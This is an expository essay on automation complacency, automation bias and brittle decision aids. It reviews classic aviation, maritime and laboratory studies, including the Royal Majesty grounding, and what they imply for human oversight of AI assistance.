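# Automation complacency and brittle decision aids: the classic findings and what they mean for AI assistance

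## Decision aids, the people who supervise them, and how both can fail

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports a study in which airline pilots used a computer program that planned new routes around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. In one test case, the program treated the weather forecast as certain and recommended a path between two severe thunderstorms. Ten pilots saw this recommendation from the start, and four chose to fly it.

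The program was a decision aid, a system that detects, diagnoses, recommends or plans while a person makes the final decision. A collision warning in a cockpit is a decision aid, and so is software that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray, or a chatbot when a doctor asks it for a diagnosis. Research on how people work with these aids began in aviation and industrial plant control and later spread to medicine. Much of it concerns two weaknesses that tend to occur together. The aid fails in a situation its designers did not foresee, and the person who should notice has stopped looking, or looks but defers to the aid's answer.

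A decision aid stops short of full automation, but the difference is one of degree. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, reproduces a ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At the first step the computer gives no help. At the next three it offers a full set of options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At the fifth it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From the seventh step on, the computer acts first and the person learns of it afterwards or not at all. Decision aids cover steps two to five. Moving from step five to step six reverses the effect of inaction, so a distracted supervisor who would have blocked the action by not responding now lets it through.

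### Why a person stays in the loop

Engineers speak of keeping a person "in the loop", meaning the cycle in which a system measures, decides, acts and measures again. The National Research Council gives typical reasons for doing so: nobody can guarantee that a complex system will never fail, the software's models of decision-making are too simple, and no designer can foresee everything that a complex environment will produce. On this view, people are flexible enough to handle the rest. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, added less technical reasons, predicting that pilots would always keep the command decisions partly because of the cost of the software and partly because of legal liability and social pressure.

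Relying on a person to catch a decision aid's errors assumes that the person's judgement stays independent of the aid. Suppose, for illustration, that an aid gives bad advice in 1 case in 100, and that a person working without it would make the same mistake in 1 in 10 of those cases. If the person judges just as well with the advice on the screen, a bad decision gets through once in 1,000 cases. If seeing the advice dulls the person's judgement so that they accept half of the bad recommendations, a bad decision gets through once in 200 cases, which is five times as often, even though the aid's own error rate hasn't changed.

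An independent check also requires more than a second person looking at the same data. The pilots in the opening case could see the forecast that the program used, but they also knew that summer storms over Texas can grow and merge quickly. The safeguard could work only if they thought of this while looking at a finished route on the map.

Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, and Curry, at NASA, observed that papers on automation tend to begin by stating that the human operator will become a monitor who takes over when the machine fails, and that people are poor monitors, likely to miss critical signals. Wiener and Curry accepted both claims, which together imply that automation gives people a job they do badly.

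A person working alone would not necessarily do better. Layton and colleagues called the extreme form of the in-the-loop argument a straw man because people also make errors, and one of their pilots chose the same poor route without any recommendation from the computer.

### Five terms and one route planner

Suppose a pilot has used a route planner on two hundred flights and it has produced a good route every time. On the next flight there are storms nearby, and the pilot accepts the proposed route without opening the weather display. This is *complacency*, which means checking an automated system less than the situation warrants, so that its failures are noticed late or not at all. On a clear day the same pilot might reasonably skip the check, and that would not be complacent even though a check was possible.

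A second pilot does open the display. It shows that the gap between the storms is narrow, but the pilot accepts the route because the planner chose it. This is *automation bias*, which means relying on an aid's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Accepting the route is an error of commission, because the pilot acts on wrong advice despite available evidence against it. Automation bias can also cause an error of omission, in which the pilot misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. This happens if a storm is building ahead and the pilot takes the lack of a warning to mean that the route is clear.

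Complacency concerns checking, so an observer can look for it in which displays a person opens and how often. Automation bias concerns the use of evidence, and an observer can look for it in what the person decides once the evidence is available. In practice the two overlap, most obviously in errors of omission, where a pilot who trusts a planner that has raised no alert also has little reason to check the displays. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on both and concludes that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

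*Brittleness* is an aid's tendency to perform well in the situations its designers anticipated and badly, often without warning, outside them. It is a defect of the machine, present whether or not anyone uses it. The range of situations in which the aid performs as intended is its *competence envelope*. For the route planner, the envelope is roughly the weather that behaves as forecast. When a volatile storm takes the flight outside it, the screen may show no sign of the change, and the route on the map can look as reliable as it did the day before.

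Brittleness is also different from an error rate. Imagine two planners that each give a bad route on 2 flights in 100. One errs at random, while the other errs only when storms are unstable, and then nearly always. A pilot who has flown mostly in settled weather will have seen the second planner succeed many times, but can learn almost nothing from that record about how it performs in unstable storms, when checking its routes matters most. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) traces the problem to the fact that designers cannot anticipate every scenario that could arise in use. Today's general-purpose AI models are uneven in a related way. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes their performance as "jagged", strong on some difficult tasks and weak on others that look simpler.

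A good supervisor would have *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with the aid's actual accuracy. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. A pilot may trust the planner but not have time to use it. Trust that exceeds what the system can do is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust.

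Lee and See add two refinements that matter when a system is brittle. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. A pilot who trusts the planner at a steady 98 per cent may be right on average but has poor resolution, because the planner is more reliable than that in settled weather and far less reliable among unstable storms. *Specificity* is how far trust is tied to a particular part or function of the system. The same planner may calculate fuel very well and assess storms badly, so a pilot with one overall opinion of it will misjudge at least one of those functions.

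### How the concern arose

The worry about complacency began with autopilots, before computers gave pilots much advice. In December 1972 an Eastern Airlines L-1011, a highly automated airliner for its day, was approaching Miami on a clear night when a landing-gear light failed to come on. The crew left the aircraft on autopilot at 2,000 feet while they checked the bulb. The autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. The instruments showed the descent, a chime sounded when the aircraft left its altitude, and a radar controller in Miami asked the crew an ambiguous question. The crew did not notice the descent, and the aircraft hit the ground. Wiener and Curry classified the crash as a failure to monitor.

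They also quoted a letter from an airline training manager about good first officers who had spent as little as eight or nine months on the L-1011. When these pilots moved to the older Boeing 707 for their first command, they showed what the manager called "inactivity or complacency", and the airline doubled their en-route training time. The letter is one manager's impression, with no comparison group. Much of the early evidence was similar, consisting of accident reports, incident reports and instructors' observations.

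The term "complacency" entered the official vocabulary in 1976. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, recounts that Billings and colleagues defined it in the coding manual for NASA's collection of aviation incident reports as a self-satisfaction that may lead to lapses of vigilance and that depends on an unjustified assumption that all is well. In 1981 Wiener described it as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion" and called for research. Both definitions describe a state of mind, which investigators cannot observe after a crash. They can easily infer it from the fact that somebody missed something, but using it to explain the miss is then circular. Defining complacency in terms of checking avoids some of this problem, because an experimenter can count checks and compare them with what the task required.

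Airlines and manufacturers were meanwhile automating as much as they could. A task force that the US airlines' trade association set up in 1989 wrote that this had seemed the right policy in the 1970s and early 1980s, when automation was expected to reduce workload and improve safety. Automation did bring many of these benefits, and Wiener and Curry did not dispute them, but they argued that the question had changed from whether a function could be automated to whether it should be. *Human Factors of Flight-deck Automation*, by Boehm-Davis, Curry and Wiener, reported on a workshop at which NASA and the industry took up the same question.

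Two passages in the 1980 paper closely anticipated later research, though Wiener and Curry had no data on either point. In the first, they guessed that moderately reliable equipment might be the most insidious, because it seems highly reliable and then fails. They reasoned that operators of very unreliable equipment expect trouble and become good at handling it, while operators seldom have to step in when equipment is very reliable. In the second, they imagined a computer that helps a captain choose an alternate airport, and asked whether it should only compute the alternatives or also suggest a "best" one.

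Wiener later went further and argued that the old advice to make people the monitors of automatic devices needed rethinking. People should return to a more active role in control, with decision support systems to help them. In other words, the decision aid came in partly as a cure for the passivity that automation had caused. (The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had set out a neighbouring problem in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983: the more a designer automates, the harder the tasks that remain for the operator.)

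Many of the decision aids of the 1980s were expert systems, programs that apply rules and facts gathered from human specialists. Others were optimizers, which search a mathematical model for the best plan. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues judged that either technique was likely to rely on an incomplete model or knowledge base in any complex real-world task. An expert system that lacks a rule for an unusual condition may still apply the rules it has and return an answer in the usual format, leaving the user to notice the gap.

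Controlled experiments followed at the end of the decade. Prinzel reports that in 1989 Thackray and Touchstone gave people a simulated air traffic control task with an aid that failed twice in two hours, and found less complacency than they had expected. Participants reacted slowly to the first failure but faster to the second. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suspected that the task had been too simple and the session too short. In 1993 they had people do several jobs at once, as pilots do, and complacency appeared. By the mid-1990s researchers could produce in a laboratory the complacency that accident investigators had previously inferred from wreckage and voice recordings.

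### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley's review *Humans and Automation* (1997) organized this work into four categories that the field still uses. One of them, *use*, refers to operators voluntarily turning automation on or off. For example, Wiener and Curry had noticed that many airline crews regularly turned off the autopilot to keep up their manual flying. Trust, workload and risk all influence such choices, but Parasuraman and Riley thought the choices were difficult to predict because they found that these factors interact in complex ways and that individuals differ greatly.

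*Misuse* is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

*Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See note that operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. According to Parasuraman and Riley, the most common cause of disuse is false alarms. The ground proximity warning system, for example, alerts pilots when they are about to fly into terrain. Such accidents fell dramatically after the US Congress made the system mandatory in 1974. Wiener and Curry judged it very favourably on balance, but reported that pilots often denounced it for its frequent false alarms. In 1978 a captain landing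 at Rochester, New York, continued his approach through three correct alerts, crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast and ran off the far end. Investigators blamed his complete lack of awareness of the aircraft's speed and descent, and Wiener and Curry give no evidence that earlier false alarms had taught him to ignore the system.

*Abuse* is a failure by designers and managers rather than operators. Designers automate a function, or managers impose the automation, without due regard for the effect on human performance, and the operator is left with whatever the machine doesn't do. One of Parasuraman and Riley's examples is a subway accident near Washington in January 1996. *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, describes how a train failed to stop at Shady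 Grove, the last station on its line, ran on into the rail yard and struck an empty train, killing the operator. After overshooting the previous station, the train had failed to receive its assigned limit of 59 miles per hour and had defaulted to the highest setting, which allowed 75. Management's policy was to refuse manual control in bad weather, so the operator had to supervise the automatic system but was not allowed to take over from it.

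Disuse of a decision aid is a failure too, though discussions of AI oversight tend to dwell on misuse. A doctor can harm a patient by dismissing a correct warning as well as by accepting a wrong diagnosis. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) observed that operators often underuse some aids and rely too heavily on others. The two failures also call for opposite design choices. Engineers who want an alarm to miss nothing will set it to sound at the slightest sign of danger. If the danger is rare, most of the alarms will be false, and people will learn to ignore them.

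## Why people miss the failures of a system that usually works

Much of the later work on complacency copies or disputes an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by keeping a drifting marker on its target, moved fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady, and watched engine gauges for abnormal readings. An automated routine helped with the gauges by detecting and correcting faults, but participants had to notice and respond to any it missed.

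The researchers varied what share of faults the routine caught. Prinzel gives the two settings as 87.5 per cent and 56.25 per cent, or 14 and 9 of every 16 faults. The routine stayed at one setting throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for the rest.

After about 20 minutes, the groups diverged. People whose routine alternated caught a little over 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while those whose routine stayed the same caught about a third. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993), which collects the team's follow-up papers for the US Navy, puts the detection rate under steady automation at 32 per cent. The same people had caught more than 75 per cent when they watched the gauges without the routine, so the faults were not hard to see.

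The routine's average accuracy cannot explain the gap. The alternating routine caught about 72 per cent of faults overall, between the rates for the two steady settings, yet the people who worked with it did much better than either steady group. According to Prinzel, the two steady groups monitored about equally badly. This is hard to explain if complacency comes from a spotless record, because the low-setting routine missed 7 of 16 faults. Both steady groups, however, worked with a routine whose performance never changed.

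Prinzel explains this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". A person forms a first impression of something, sees nothing that contradicts it, and stops reconsidering it. Automation that alternates between high and low reliability would keep giving the person reason to reconsider. The explanation fits the results, but it came after them, and the experiment did not measure whether participants had formed such commitments.

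The second part of the study is more useful for finding the cause. When people only had to watch the gauges, they detected the faults the automation missed very efficiently, whether the routine was steady or variable. The steady routine therefore seemed to make people less watchful only when they were also steering and managing fuel. This also fits the single-task experiment four years earlier in which Thackray and Touchstone did not find much complacency.

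### Rarer failures and more experienced people

A routine that misses one fault in eight is a poor model of an autopilot, which may run for months without trouble. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, came closer by having the automation fail only once. People were worse at catching the failure when they had other tasks to do, and when it came late in the session rather than early. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, found that monitoring got worse as reliability rose. This may be consistent with the equal scores of the two steady groups in the 1993 study, because both systems in that study were unreliable by aviation standards.

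In one of the papers that Morrison collected, eight experienced pilots did the same simulation and caught about 70 per cent of the faults by hand but about 55 per cent when backing up the routine. The drop was in the same direction as the non-pilots' but much smaller, and eight people is a small group. In their review of the wider literature, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that the effect appears in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

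There is no obvious reason why practice with a working machine should help people catch its failures, since their checks turn up nothing. Practice that includes failures gives them something to find, and researchers have tried it as a form of training.

Prinzel describes a 1997 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people were missing faults simply because the gauges sat off to one side of the screen. They moved the gauges to the centre, but people still missed faults when the automation's reliability stayed constant.

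### From a busy operator to a missed fault

These results suggest why people miss the failures. Someone with three tasks can look closely at only one display at a time. The steering marker drifts constantly, and neglecting it has visible effects within seconds. The fuel levels also need regular action. The gauges usually need none, because the routine deals with most faults before the person has to. Checking the gauges therefore takes time from steering and usually turns up nothing for the person to fix.

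As a person keeps checking the gauges and finding nothing wrong, they check less often. Gauge faults in the simulation are brief, so a fault that starts and ends between checks goes unseen. This is also why monitoring is much easier when it is the only task. With nothing else competing for attention, the person keeps checking often, however much they trust the automated routine.

The scores at the two steady settings may have been equal because a fault that nobody notices does not make the routine seem less reliable. The low-setting routine missed 7 of every 16 faults, but a person who catches 32 per cent of those will see only about 2. To that person, a routine that fails nearly half the time looks much like one that fails one time in eight.

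The weak point in this account is the claim that people stop checking enough. The 1993 experiment provided indirect evidence for it. Parasuraman and colleagues counted the faults people detected and inferred the lack of checking from the ones they missed.

### How often should anyone look?

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, argued that a missed fault does not prove complacency. A person who has several things to watch must neglect each of them some of the time, so even someone who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often an ideal observer would look at the automated display and show that the person looked less often.

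Suppose that automation fails with probability *p* in each short interval of work, that a missed failure loses *C* units of value, and that a check loses *c* units, counting whatever the person neglects in order to make it. Checking is worthwhile only if *pC* is greater than *c*. If *p* is 0.001, *C* is 500 and *c* is 1, not checking loses an average of 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 units per interval, which is less than the 1 unit lost by checking. The ideal observer in this example therefore never checks and misses every failure. An experimenter who scored only detections would record a rate of zero and interpret it as extreme complacency.

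*Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (Moray, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of operator by how often they check the system. Complacent operators check too seldom, sceptical operators check too often, and "eutactic" operators check about as often as they should. Any of them can miss a failure or happen to catch one.

The answer in the worked example depends on its assumption that a failure does all its damage at once, but many failures persist and get worse. Suppose an undetected failure costs 5 units for every interval it lasts, with the same probability of failure and the same cost of checking. If the person checks every *n* intervals, a failure goes unseen for *n*/2 intervals on average, so the cost per interval is 1/*n* for the checks plus 0.001 × 5 × *n*/2 for the damage. The total is lowest at *n* = 20, so the ideal observer still checks seldom, but a person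 who never checks is making a serious mistake.

Moray and Inagaki's argument is correct but limited, and it narrows what the 1993 result can establish. The experiment showed that steady automation combined with other work makes people miss faults they could otherwise see. Detection rates alone cannot show whether those people were checking less than they should have, because the rates don't measure the harm done by a missed fault or a moment's bad steering. This distinction matters less to a designer than it may seem, because a system that relies on a person to catch its failures is unsafe if the person misses them, even if the person's attention was perfectly rational.

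### What people actually look at

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in future air traffic management*, tracked the eyes of air traffic controllers who had an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting courses. At one point the aid failed to flag a conflict. Controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less than they did when working without the aid. This supports the 1993 study's inference that people looked less. It doesn't fully answer Moray, since having a good aid is a reason to look at the radar somewhat less.

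Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, came closer to a proper standard. Their participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults in the system. The researchers knew which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could compare these with the readings participants opened. Participants tended to open too few to verify the diagnosis completely, but even an ideal observer might not check every reading if the aid is nearly always right.

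*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the ideal way to monitor the flight simulation by assigning a cost to each pattern of looking, and found that the best pattern should be the same whatever the routine's reliability. In data from earlier experiments, people with a steady, highly reliable routine monitored less efficiently by this measure. This is some evidence against Moray's more charitable reading, that their monitoring might have been close to ideal. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. If complacency grows out of uneventful experience, their monitoring should have become worse, and the paper concludes that complacency does not explain the poor performance.

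The evidence that people look less at a reliable system's displays is stronger than the evidence that they look too little. Eye tracking is also limited because a person can look straight at a display without taking in what it shows.

### Handing the task back for ten minutes

If a person misses failures because they have disengaged from the automated task, a simple remedy is to have them do it by hand now and then. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reported that this improved monitoring. The team's earlier papers for the Navy give figures for the same method.

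Eighteen non-pilots did the flight simulation in three 30-minute sessions, divided into nine ten-minute blocks. A control group had the gauge routine throughout. A second group took over the gauges for the whole of the fifth block and then, after a warning, handed them back. In a third group, only members whose detection rate had fallen below a set standard had to do this. In the first four blocks, all three groups caught about 35 per cent of the faults that the routine missed. After the manual block, the second and third groups caught about 62 per cent, and the control group did not improve as much.

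Both ways of choosing who took over worked about equally well, but this may be weak evidence that they are equally good. According to one account of the method, the standard was 57 per cent. Average detection was near 35 per cent, so most people in the third group probably fell below the standard and received the same treatment as the second group.

The benefit faded over the following blocks. In another experiment the researchers returned the gauges to manual control twice, in the fifth and eighth of twelve blocks, and detection stayed higher than it had been at the start. Experienced pilots also improved after a single manual block. Still, 62 per cent is below the 75 per cent or more that people detected by hand in the 1993 study, so the return to manual control recovered much, but not all, of the loss.

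In a related experiment, preliminary results showed that performance got worse as the number of switches between manual and automated steering rose. Steering could be automated for two minutes at a time, and either the person or the computer made between 3 and 10 switches in a 20-minute session. The decline was smaller when people controlled the switching themselves.

It is less clear why ten minutes of manual work should help. It might restore the habit of scanning the gauges, or it might show people how often faults occur. Comparing the groups in these experiments cannot show which explanation is right. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* notes that researchers understood well when complacency occurs and when it is prevented, but had little strong psychological theory to explain it. The paper offers a computational model as an explanation.

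Manual interludes are harder to use in practice because most real equipment seldom fails. In the simulation, a person who took over the gauges met several faults within minutes, but on most real equipment the operator would just see ten more minutes of normal readings. An interlude also helps only if the person goes back to the original evidence, and the crew of one ship had a manual routine that didn't require this.

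### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty, which Lee and See used as an example of misuse, left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. It ran aground near Nantucket at 22:25 the next day with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to a loose cable.

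About 52 minutes after departure, the cable between the ship's GPS receiver and its antenna came partly apart. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's heading and speed since the last known point and does not correct for wind or current. The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm. After that, the only sign on the bridge was the abbreviations SOL and DR on a screen about three inches high. The receiver had a connection for a louder external alarm, but nobody had wired one up.

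The autopilot steered by the position it got from the receiver. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not read that mark. Its designers had not expected a device that identified itself as a GPS receiver to send anything except satellite positions.

As a further safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But the receiver was also on dead reckoning, and both devices used the same compass and speed readings, so their positions agreed almost exactly even though both were wrong. The alarm did not sound while wind and sea pushed the ship about 17 miles off its track.

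The captain required the officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, and they did, reading the coordinates from the same GPS screen that was displaying SOL and DR. All the officers knew what those letters meant, but testified that they had not seen them on the voyage. They would have seemed diligent to anyone counting how often they looked at the screen. The plotted positions always agreed with the autopilot's map because both came from the same faulty source.

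The ship also carried an independent system, a Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from land-based radio stations. It was giving the correct position when the ship ran aground. Two officers said they had compared it with the GPS from time to time. The chief officer recalled a difference of only about a mile at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, which is hard to reconcile with how far off course the ship was by then. The NTSB concluded that the crew had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

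As the ship neared the coast, the officers could check its GPS position against buoys and lights. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The glare of the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, but he accepted it as the buoy because the GPS showed the ship on track. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck some 17 miles west of the lanes. After dark, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which the NTSB later placed on Nantucket. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. He never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts then reported blue and white water dead ahead.

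A depth alarm might still have prevented the grounding. The officers said they normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. Investigators found it set to zero, the setting for use in port. Set to 3 metres, it could have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the ship ran aground.

By the NTSB's count, the error went undetected for more than 34 hours, longer than the 24 that Lee and See give. Moray's defence of the rational observer is weakest here, because the failure persisted and grew worse while the officers were already stopping every hour to write down a position. Suppose that also reading the second receiver took ten dollars' worth of an officer's time. Given the $7 million loss, the reading would have been worth taking if it had more than a 1 in 700,000 chance of preventing the grounding.

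The officers' experience helps to explain why they did not bother. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years. When the signal occasionally degraded, the map on the radar screen jumped about and the autopilot's alarm usually went off, so the crew learned to expect a GPS failure to be conspicuous. They may have come to rely on the alarm alone, although it was meant as a backup to the letters on the receiver's screen, which were the primary sign of trouble. The NTSB called this "primary/backup inversion", a term borrowed from Wiener and Curry. This time the alarm could not detect the kind of failure that occurred.

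The 1993 experiment, which the NTSB cited as evidence that people monitor automation poorly, only loosely matches what happened on the bridge. In the laboratory, people missed faults because other tasks competed for their attention, and they did very well when monitoring was all they had to do. The NTSB describes officers reduced to passive monitoring and does not suggest that they were overloaded. A four-hour watch over equipment that seldom fails may dull attention in ways that a half-hour session with frequent faults does not. Some of what went wrong was also bad seamanship, and the second officer's false report kept the captain from investigating. The NTSB's finding of probable cause therefore lists the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on what the lookouts told him.

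The autopilot's manufacturer had anticipated part of this. In its navigation manual, it described the navigator as an overseer and warned that the navigator might lose interest in overseeing equipment that worked perfectly. It suggested more automation, so that a machine would do the supervising.

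## Acting on wrong advice and missing what the aid does not flag

The officers of the Royal Majesty made both kinds of error that automation bias can produce. They missed the loss of the satellite signal, which was an error of omission, and trusted the GPS position over the lookouts' reports, which was an error of commission.

Acting on wrong advice and missing a problem the aid does not flag need different explanations. Wrong advice arrives at a definite moment, when the person can check it, so a researcher has to explain why the person did not check or why the check failed. When the aid misses a problem, nothing changes on the screen. The person can catch the problem only by constantly watching the other evidence, even though there is usually nothing to find. A remedy for wrong advice may therefore not help people catch the problems an aid misses.

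### An aid that raised the average score

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on several years of such work. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator. They steered with a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and other buttons when any of four gauges entered its red zone. The 100 events were spread over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

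Half of the students had a computer aid that was meant to display a message about each event and recommend a response. The aid was right for 88 events, showed nothing for six, and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students had good reason to follow the gauges and map whenever the aid disagreed with them.

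Students with the aid failed to respond to 41 per cent of the events it did not flag, compared with 3 per cent of the same events for students without an aid. Students with the aid followed its wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. There is no comparable figure for the other group, because they had no aid to follow.

The aid was still useful overall. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students gave about 83 correct responses with the aid and about 72 without it. On the other 12, students with the aid gave about six fewer correct responses. Their total was 88.7 out of 100, compared with 83.7 without the aid. An organisation that looked only at the total would conclude that the aid had reduced human error, and it would be right unless the 12 events included the dangerous ones.

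The researchers counted any response to the six unflagged events, even the wrong button, as evidence that the student had noticed, which affects how to read the 3 per cent. On the 88 ordinary events, a wrong button counted as an error, so part of the aid's benefit may have come from showing students which button to press. The gap between 41 and 3 per cent doesn't depend on this difference in scoring, because both groups were scored the same way.

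The students guessed, on average, that the aid had flagged about 81 per cent of events. It had flagged 94 per cent, so it is hard to blame their errors on an inflated belief in its accuracy. Both kinds of error were more common among students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. They were asked about this at the end of the session, so some may have been explaining behaviour they had already noticed in themselves.

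### Pilots and a false engine fire

Students have little training and nothing at stake, so the team also tested professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), studied pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before flying, the pilots were reminded that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system displayed a false fire message, and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine.

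In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew this but had shut the engine down anyway. They may have acted quickly because delay is dangerous in a real fire, but their answers weaken that defence.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that were not there. Some pilots may have believed at the time that they had seen confirmation of the computer's message. Others may have filled in the memory later, while explaining a decision that made sense only if the confirmation had existed. Either way, an investigator who asks pilots whether they checked may get a sincere but wrong answer.

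The researchers tried to improve performance by making some pilots accountable for it, but this had no significant effect. When they looked again at the data, they found that pilots who felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this does not show that feeling accountable causes checking.

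### Adding a second person, a warning and a prompt

Airliners carry two pilots, and many workplaces rely on a colleague to catch what one person misses. Skitka tested whether a second person helps catch errors by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped monitor the displays and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

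Pairs did no better than individuals on either error. Across the whole experiment, the average was 1.85 omissions (31 per cent) and 3.25 commissions, each out of six. If two people each missed 31 per cent of the unflagged events independently, both would miss the same event about 10 per cent of the time, or roughly 0.6 events out of six. The pairs missed far more. One possible explanation is "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. Another is that the multiplication problems took the co-pilot's eyes off the displays.

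The same experiment compared three kinds of training. The researchers told one group of students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

The prompt made no difference, and the order to verify did not reliably help. Students who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those told only that they could check. None of the methods reduced omissions. *Automation bias and errors* (2000) reports the same difference between the two kinds of error. A likely reason is that each instruction from the aid can remind a trained person of the warning, but there is no such reminder when the aid misses an event.

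### What happens to the contrary evidence

A person can follow wrong advice because they never open the display that contradicts it, because they open it but fail to take in what it shows, or because they notice the conflict and decide that the aid is more likely to be right. All three lead to the same wrong action, so researchers cannot tell them apart by counting commission errors.

To test the last possibility, Skitka ran three questionnaire experiments in which students did not have to check the gauges themselves. The 200 students imagined an aircraft, a car or a nuclear plant in which the computer and the gauges disagreed. Skitka told them how reliable each source was and asked which they would follow. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so the students had no general preference for the computer. In the aircraft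 scenario, they usually chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, rather than because they discount what they find when they do.

The questionnaires did show that students leaned towards shutting down the reactor in the nuclear scenario, whether the computer or the gauges indicated a problem. In the simulator, the aid's wrong instructions called for action, while the gauges usually indicated that none was needed. Some of what looked like deference to the computer may therefore have been a preference for acting.

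A questionnaire also presents the contradiction in a sentence and attaches a percentage to each source, whereas a busy operator has to find the relevant readings and work out that they conflict with the diagnosis. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people did when they had to find the conflict themselves.

Their 56 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system of the kind Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had used earlier. Fourteen diagnosed faults by hand, while the other 42 had an aid that proposed a diagnosis and, in some versions, also recommended or carried out the repair. Students had to click on a reading to see it, and it stayed visible for ten seconds, so the researchers had a record of every check. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly during the experiment and then got the next one wrong.

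The researchers had warned the students to check each diagnosis, and while the aid was working properly, the students opened about 93 per cent of the readings they needed to do so. Yet when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 accepted it, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Seven of the 18 had not completed the check, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

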